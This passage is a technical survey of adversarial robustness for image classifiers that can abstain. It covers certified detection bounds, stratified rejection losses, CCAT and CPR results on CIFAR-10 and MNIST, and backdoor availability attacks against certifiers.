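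A certified detector could do much better than 39% at 8/255 without contradicting anything known about classification, so this close match is not a mathematical limit. Given unlimited time, one could certify any robust network by checking every point in a ball. Classifiers trained on attacks resist known attacks at 4/255 on about 79% of CIFAR-10 pictures, twice the certified share.

### What several abstain classes can change

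The theorem applies unchanged to a network with several abstain classes, because they all mean "refuse" and can be merged into one without changing any label or refusal. Extra classes may make a good region of refusal easier to learn or verify, as they did for Baharlouei and colleagues. But some classifier with no abstain classes achieves at ε/2 whatever a network with ten achieves at ε.

The theorem does not apply directly to the verified errors in the 2023 tables, because the tables count some refusals of original inputs as successes. The theorem requires the original input to be labelled correctly in every success. Otherwise, a detector that refuses everything could count as successful, even though the classifier built from it would only guess.

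The converse also allows a comparison at 16/255, where recent studies of certified training report no results. If SortNet, which has no abstain class, refuses every picture without a certificate at 8/255, it becomes a detector whose robust risk at 16/255 is at most 59.61%, its verified error at 8/255. The network with several abstain classes has a robust risk of at least 66.25% at 16/255. Even plain IBP, as tuned in 2026, implies a better detector than that, with 64.65%. Newer classifiers with a simple refusal rule therefore already do better than the abstain-class network at 16/255, the radius that had looked most favorable to abstain classes.

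However, robust risk with detection doesn't capture one advantage of a learned abstain class. In the invented network from the first section, the label is safe up to 0.225 without an abstain class. A rule that refuses every input without a certificate at just under 0.225 therefore rules out wrong labels up to almost 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the learned abstain class. But this rule refuses the original input after the slightest change in the wrong direction, while the network with the learned class keeps the correct label up to 0.1625. If the rule's radius is lowered to 0.125, it rules out wrong labels up to 0.35, the same as the learned class, but keeps the correct label only up to 0.1. The learned class is therefore better for someone who wants both guarantees.

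### An attacker who cannot choose the direction

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves a result that seems to contradict all this. A classifier that can abstain can withstand a certain attacker that defeats every classifier forced to answer. The attacker works in feature space, where each input is a point whose coordinates are the values of the network's last hidden layer. A tiny change to a picture can move this point a long way. In the simplest version of the attack model, the attacker can move the point any distance, but only along a random line.

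Without a reject option, nearly every example of at least one class is vulnerable with a probability of about one half or more. Almost all the data sit near the centre of a large enough ball in feature space. With two or more labels, at least one label covers at most half of that ball. For an example with that label, a random point in the ball has at least about a one-half chance of having a different label, and the attacker can move as far as needed to reach it.

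The classifier that succeeds finds the nearest training example and copies its label if the distance is less than τ. Otherwise it refuses. The attacker now wins only if the random line passes within τ of a training example from another class. If all of those are at least r away, the probability is at most

m · (τ/r)^(n − 1)

for m training examples and n dimensions. With 50,000 examples and τ equal to half of r, the formula says nothing in 10 dimensions, where it exceeds 1. In 31 dimensions it gives about 0.005%.

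Real features are less well separated. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, tested the method on 512-dimensional features of CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack succeeded against an ordinary linear classifier on every picture. With τ = 2, it still succeeded against the nearest-neighbour rule on 33.4%. Deleting training examples too close to another class reduced this to 4.8%, but the rule then refused 3.3% of unaltered pictures.

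The two theorems are compatible because this attacker's direction is random and the designer must fix the classifier before knowing it. If the classifier knew the direction, it could search along the line through the incoming point in that direction for a point that the detector accepts. The original point is on that line, and a robust detector either rejects or correctly labels every point on it, so the classifier would always recover the correct label. Rejection would then have no advantage, not even the factor of two. Without knowing the direction, the classifier would have to search the whole space, where it would find accepted points of every class.

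Unlimited distance matters too, since half of an unlimited distance is still unlimited. But it does not make rejection useful on its own, because an attacker who could also choose the direction could move the point onto a training example of another class, and a detector would fail too.

Real attackers are closer to that last case than to a random line, because they follow the network's gradients towards a wrong label, although they can move only a limited distance. Balcan and colleagues extend the guarantee to directions that are not uniformly random, but the error bound grows as the directions become more concentrated. They present the model as an abstraction and suggest adding a distance test to the last layer of a trained network. The suggestion is sensible, but it isn't evidence that rejection improves on the factor of two against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks.

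### Seeing the test inputs first

Rejection may also achieve more in transduction, where the learner receives the unlabelled test inputs, possibly after an attack, before labelling them. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies Tramèr's converse in this setting. If some classifier is robust at 2ε, the known guarantee for transduction alone covers attacks up to ε, while the paper's guarantee for transduction with rejection covers attacks up to 3ε. However, the learner may fail to find a model that satisfies its conditions, and then the guarantee does not hold.

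Their bounds on the amount of training data needed suggest that rejection contributes little by itself. With or without rejection, the bound grows exponentially with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. With transduction, it grows only linearly.

A practical version of the method reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the strongest attacks tried, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier method. However, the earlier method had to label altered pictures correctly, while this one could also refuse them. By the converse, a classifier with 79% at 4/255 would imply a slow detector with 79% at 8/255, so the gain is within what the factor of two in perturbation size allows.

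### Injected inputs

Tramèr's theorem assumes that the attacker starts from a genuine input. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, drop this assumption. Their learner receives a stream of T inputs, most of them genuine, into which an attacker can insert anything. After each decision the learner sees the correct label but is never told whether the input was genuine. Every wrong label counts as an error, while a refusal counts as one only if the input was genuine.

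Rejection can help a lot here if the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs. With this knowledge, an earlier algorithm keeps the total number of errors to the order of d² log T, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of inputs. Edelman and Goel prove that without it, the total can be of order √T even when d is 1. For d = 1 and a million inputs, d² log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

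The proof divides the stream into about √T blocks and picks one at random to be genuine. The learner cannot tell from the inputs which block that is. Refusing an input counts as an error only if the input is genuine, so each refusal adds about 1/√T errors on average. The labels are designed so that each guess adds about as many, so over T inputs any learner makes on the order of √T errors on average.

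Edelman and Goel also give the first guarantee of this kind for classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, with errors of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. They leave open whether any useful guarantee exists in three or more dimensions. Tramèr's theorem does not apply to injected inputs, because an injected input need not have an original nearby whose label a search could recover.

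## The cost of rejecting inputs that could have been classified

Neither a no-wrong-label certificate nor robust risk with detection penalises a refusal that an attacker forces with a tiny change to the input. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue that such refusals can be burdensome. If a self-driving system rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to adjust the speed, even though the network could have classified the sign correctly.

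The main example is CCAT (confidence-calibrated adversarial training), a detector without an abstain class that rejects an input when the probability of its top label is too low. According to *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), CCAT trains a network to be confident on unaltered pictures and less confident as the perturbation grows, until it gives all labels equal probability.

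On MNIST, CCAT can be made to reject 99.30% of the test digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255. It still scores well on the usual measures, rejecting only 1.82% of unaltered digits and reaching 75.50% robust accuracy with detection under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

The training target probably explains most of this. For a perturbation of size r, the target is a weighted average of the correct label and a uniform distribution over all ten labels, with weight (1 − r/0.3)^10 on the correct label. At r = 0.02 that weight is 50%, so CCAT is trained to give the correct label a confidence of only 55%. The rejection threshold must be much higher, because unaltered digits get confidences near 100% and Chen and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 1% of those that CCAT labels correctly.

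### A loss that depends on the size of the change

In the stratified rejection setting of Chen and colleagues, every refusal has a loss between 0 and 1. The loss depends on r, the distance between the altered input and the original, and never rises as r grows. A small change should leave the picture easy to classify, while a large one may make refusal the best option. They use two loss functions:

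- The step loss is 1 if r is at most α₀·ε, and 0 beyond that.
- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t. With t = 1 it falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, and with a larger t it falls faster.

A wrong label always has a loss of 1. The robust loss is the average, over all inputs, of the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation within ε. An input's loss is therefore 1 if the attacker can reach a wrong label. Otherwise, it depends on the nearest perturbed input that the classifier refuses to label.

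The table works this out for five invented pictures with ε = 8/255. Distances are in units of 1/255.

| Picture | Nearest refusal | Nearest wrong label | Step loss, α₀ = 0.1 | Ramp loss, t = 1 | Ramp loss, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | beyond 8 | beyond 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | beyond 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| C | 2 | beyond 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.4 | beyond 8 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
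| Average | | | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Robust risk with detection is 0.20 for this set because only E fails. Ordinary robust error, which counts every refusal as an error, is 0.80.

### The robustness curve

The right loss function depends on the application, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve from which anyone can compute the total loss for their own choice. For each α between 0 and 1, an input passes if it meets two conditions:

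- Every version within αε gets the correct label.
- No version within ε gets a wrong label.

The curve of robust error gives the share of inputs that fail at each α. At α = 0 it equals robust risk with detection, and at α = 1 it equals the ordinary robust error. For the five pictures, it starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.4 at α = 0.05, when D starts to fail. It reaches 0.6 at α = 0.25, when C starts to fail, and 0.8 at α = 0.75, when B does.

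The total loss under a step loss is the height of the curve at α₀, here 0.4. Under the ramp loss with t = 1, it is the area under the curve:

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.59

A larger t gives more weight to the left end of the curve, where even tiny changes must not cause a refusal.

CCAT's results on MNIST at ε = 0.4 show why testing a single value of α is not enough. CCAT fails on 24.5% of digits at α = 0 and 25.2% at α = 0.01, but on 99.4% at α = 0.05.

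### When rejection lowers the total loss

To find out when a reject option helps, Chen and colleagues take any two-class classifier that always answers. They then make it refuse every input within a distance δε of its decision boundary, for some δ between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that the new classifier's robust error at α is at most the old classifier's ordinary robust error at this radius:

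max( (α + δ)·ε, (1 − δ)·ε )

The proof considers the two ways to fail. If the new classifier refuses some version within αε, the boundary is at most δε further away, so it lies within (α + δ)ε of the original. If the new classifier accepts a wrong label within ε, the point in question lies at least δε beyond the boundary. The boundary is then within (1 − δ)ε of the original. (The same argument works for more than two classes.)

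The theorem implies that a wider band of refusals protects better against wrong labels but makes refusals after small changes more likely. For α below 1 − δ, the bound is at least as good as the old classifier's robust error at ε, but above that the new classifier may do worse.

The best choice for a given α is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes both radii equal to (1 + α)ε/2. At α = 0 the radii are 0.5ε, which is Tramèr's factor of two. At α = 0.1 they are 0.55ε, so preventing rejection for changes of size up to 0.1ε requires only a 10% larger radius from the underlying classifier. That seems a small increase for avoiding behaviour like CCAT's.

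Whether rejection lowers the total loss depends on how far the inputs are from the boundary. Take ε = 8/255, δ = ¼ and the ramp loss with t = 1, so that the classifier refuses everything within 2/255 of the boundary:

- An input 5/255 from the boundary has a loss of 1 with or without rejection.
- At 7/255, rejection lowers the loss from 1 to 0.375, because an attacker can force a refusal with a change of 5/255 but can no longer force a wrong label.
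- At 9/255, rejection raises the loss from 0 to 0.125.

If the inputs' distances from the boundary are spread evenly between 6/255 and 10/255, rejection reduces their average loss from 0.5 to 0.25. If nearly all of the inputs are more than 8/255 from the boundary, rejection raises their average loss.

### Rejecting inputs whose label is unstable

Chen and colleagues approximate this rule with consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). Like Laidlaw and Feizi's 2019 baseline, CPR attacks each input and rejects it if the attack changes the label.

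On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack inside CPR uses ten steps and a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. Chen and colleagues chose this radius so that CPR would reject about 5% of the validation images that the classifier labels correctly.

The curve was estimated with two kinds of attack. Some search for a refusal close to the original input, and others search for an accepted wrong label anywhere in the ball. The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a standard method of training against attacks. Here it was trained at 8/255, so the attacks at 16/255 are larger than any used in training.

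| Method | 8/255, step loss with α₀ = 0.05 | 8/255, ramp loss with t = 2 | 16/255, step loss with α₀ = 0.05 | 16/255, ramp loss with t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| One learned abstain class | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.781 | 0.787 |

Chen and colleagues report that CPR reduces the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% in relative terms. The smallest reduction in their main comparisons is from 0.849 to 0.787. An appendix adds the ramp loss with t = 1, which penalises refusals of large changes more heavily. With this loss, the reduction at 16/255 is only 5.8%, from 0.849 to 0.800.

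Part of the improvement comes from the reject option. The same TRADES network without it has a loss of 0.513 at 8/255, whatever the loss function. But CPR rejects 9.57% of unaltered test images, and the share it labels correctly falls from 82.1% to about 78.0%. It also needs ten extra forward and backward passes per input.

CPR does not always have the lowest loss. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, its loss with t = 2 is 0.130, compared with 0.075 for TRADES with a confidence threshold. Digits are fairly easy to classify even after large changes, and CPR rejects many that the TRADES network labels correctly.

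The network with a learned abstain class has the same loss under every loss function, so attackers gained almost nothing by forcing it to abstain. The objection therefore doesn't apply to this network. But its abstain class seems to have achieved little, since TRADES without a reject option has a lower loss. Chen and colleagues trained this network on attacks instead of interval bounds, so certified networks with abstain classes may behave differently.

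None of these results is certified, and stronger attacks could raise the losses. At α = 0, CPR's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.5% under a standard set of attacks but 57.2% under one designed for CPR. CCAT's fell from 38.2% to 8.8% at 16/255 when Chen and colleagues replaced the original CCAT paper's attack with a stronger one.

### How to certify the curve

For a network with M abstain classes, a verifier could compute a guaranteed version of the curve. An input passes at α if two certificates succeed:

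- Within ε, the no-wrong-label certificate of Baharlouei and colleagues succeeds.
- Within αε, the ordinary certificate for the correct label y succeeds, with the abstain classes among its rivals.

The first certificate already rules out wrong labels in the smaller ball, so for the second, the verifier only has to prove that y scores at least as high as each abstain class there. That means bounding M separate leads, which plain IBP can do without mixing weights.

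In the invented network with one abstain class, the score of the correct label y exceeds the abstain score by h1 − 4·h2 + 0.3. Within a radius r, IBP gives h1 ≥ 1.8 − 2r and h2 ≤ 0.2 + 2r, so this margin is at least 1.3 − 10r and is provably positive up to r = 0.13. IBP also proves that no wrong label wins within ε = 0.2. The input therefore passes up to α = 0.13/0.2 = 0.65, and its ramp loss with t = 1 is provably at most 0.35. The true loss is 0.19 because the network actually keeps the correct label up to a radius of 0.1625.

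Searching for the largest certified α on each test input would give the whole curve. Inputs whose proofs fail count as failures, so this curve is an upper bound on the true one, and the formula of Chen and colleagues converts it into an upper bound on the total robust loss.

No published work seems to report such a curve for a network with abstain classes. Baharlouei and colleagues give one verified error for each test radius, which isn't enough to determine how small a change can force a refusal. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) proves a related result for classifiers that abstain wherever their base classifier is not robust. If the base classifier is robust over the ball of radius 2γ around an input, an attacker limited to perturbations of up to γ cannot force such a classifier to abstain on that input.

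Existing certificates for networks without abstain classes imply points on a certified curve. For example, SortNet certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. If it rejects every input that it cannot certify at 4/255, the images certified at 8/255 keep their correct label within 4/255 and get no wrong label within 12/255, so they pass at ε = 12/255 and α = ⅓. GloRo networks compute both radii by formula, so computing their whole curve takes almost no extra work.

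### Making a certified system refuse on demand

Forced refusals can also overload whatever handles the rejected inputs. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies systems that try to certify each prediction as it is made. If certification fails, the system abstains and passes the input to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a slower program.

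The average time per input is the network's time plus a times the fallback's time, where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. If the network takes 0.01 seconds and the fallback is a reviewer who takes 10 seconds, the average is 0.51 seconds at an abstention rate of 5% and 9.01 seconds at 90%. A team of reviewers hired to handle a 5% rate would have 18 times as much work at 90%. In an app store that scans uploads for malware, this could stop all new releases.

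The attack plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a network learns in training and shows only when an input contains a particular mark. Backdoors usually cause a wrong label, but this one makes the certificate fail. Lorenz and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies the trained network and a weaker attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data.

On traffic signs, the weaker attacker added 1% extra examples. When the victim used certified training, the share of signs with a certificate at a radius of 0.005 fell from 83.2% to 82.2% for unmarked signs and from 83.0% to 40.8% for marked ones. Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor, since test images do not contain the mark.

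The effect on MNIST was larger. According to the abstract, 1% poisoned data can lower the certified share by up to 95 percentage points, but in the detailed results that drop comes from the attacker who controls training. Adding 1% poisoned data lowered the share by at most 77 points in one experiment and about 85 in another.

Under the weaker attack, certified training at large radii seemed to preserve certificates but not accuracy. At a radius of 0.05, the network still had certificates for 93.6% of marked digits, but most of them must have been for wrong labels, because accuracy on marked digits, averaged over networks trained for five radii, was only 8.8%.

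Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences. Removing inactive neurons raised the certified share of marked digits from 15.6% to at most 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for unmarked digits. The other two defences did not detect the backdoor, probably because they search for a mark that pushes inputs towards a particular label.

They propose several remedies:

- The fallback should be able to handle the full load, not just occasional difficult cases.
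- Designers should avoid abstentions where they can, and otherwise prove a worst-case limit on how often an attacker can force them.
- New training methods should come with guarantees against tampered data.

Only the first of these is available now, and it gives up much of the saving from automation. A certified robustness curve would help with the second by bounding the effect of small changes to an input. It would not stop a backdoor, because the mark can change a few pixels by far more than ε.

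### What a certificate means once the system is in use

The wrong but certified digits illustrate a general point about certificates made in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025). A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different output, but it does not prove that the output is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. For example, a classifier that gives every picture the same label has a certificate for every picture.

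Researchers avoid this problem by starting from unaltered images with known labels, but a deployed system can't do that. Adversarial examples can also have certificates. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who sees the certified radius learns where not to search for adversarial examples, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

An ordinary certificate is still useful to the operator if the attacker is limited to ε. Suppose the system certifies the label "cat" within ε of the incoming picture. The original picture is also within ε, so the network would have labelled it a cat too. The label is then as reliable as the network's labels on unaltered pictures. This argument fails if the attacker makes a larger change or one that the chosen norm doesn't limit, such as a rotation.

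With abstain classes, the same check gives a weaker result. If the system proves only that every picture in the ball gets "cat" or a refusal, the network might have refused the original picture, and an attacker could have turned that refusal into a wrong answer. An operator who wants to rely on an accepted label should therefore require the ordinary certificate for it, with the abstain classes counted as rival classes.

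Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other security measures. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is reliably informative in practice. That supports refusing uncertified inputs, even though doing so also lets attackers cause refusals.

### When a refusal is still the better outcome

The losses of Chen and colleagues penalize a refusal after a tiny change as heavily as a wrong label, although they note that abstaining is often far safer. If a refusal is penalized at most a tenth as heavily as a wrong label, the average ramp loss for the five pictures with t = 1 falls from 0.59 to 0.24, close to the 0.20 obtained by ignoring forced refusals. The objection therefore matters most where refusals are nearly as harmful as mistakes, or where attackers can force so many refusals that the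 fallback fails.

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) gives a more formal reason to keep the option to abstain. It studies a decision-maker who applies a threshold to a single number that people may manipulate. If the decision-maker abstains optimally, having the option never makes the outcome worse, however large the penalty for abstaining, because the decision-maker can always choose not to use it. But there is no guarantee that a trained network abstains optimally.

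The decision-maker's costs also leave out the effects on people whose cases the system refuses. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that such systems may refuse some groups more often than others, and that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve.
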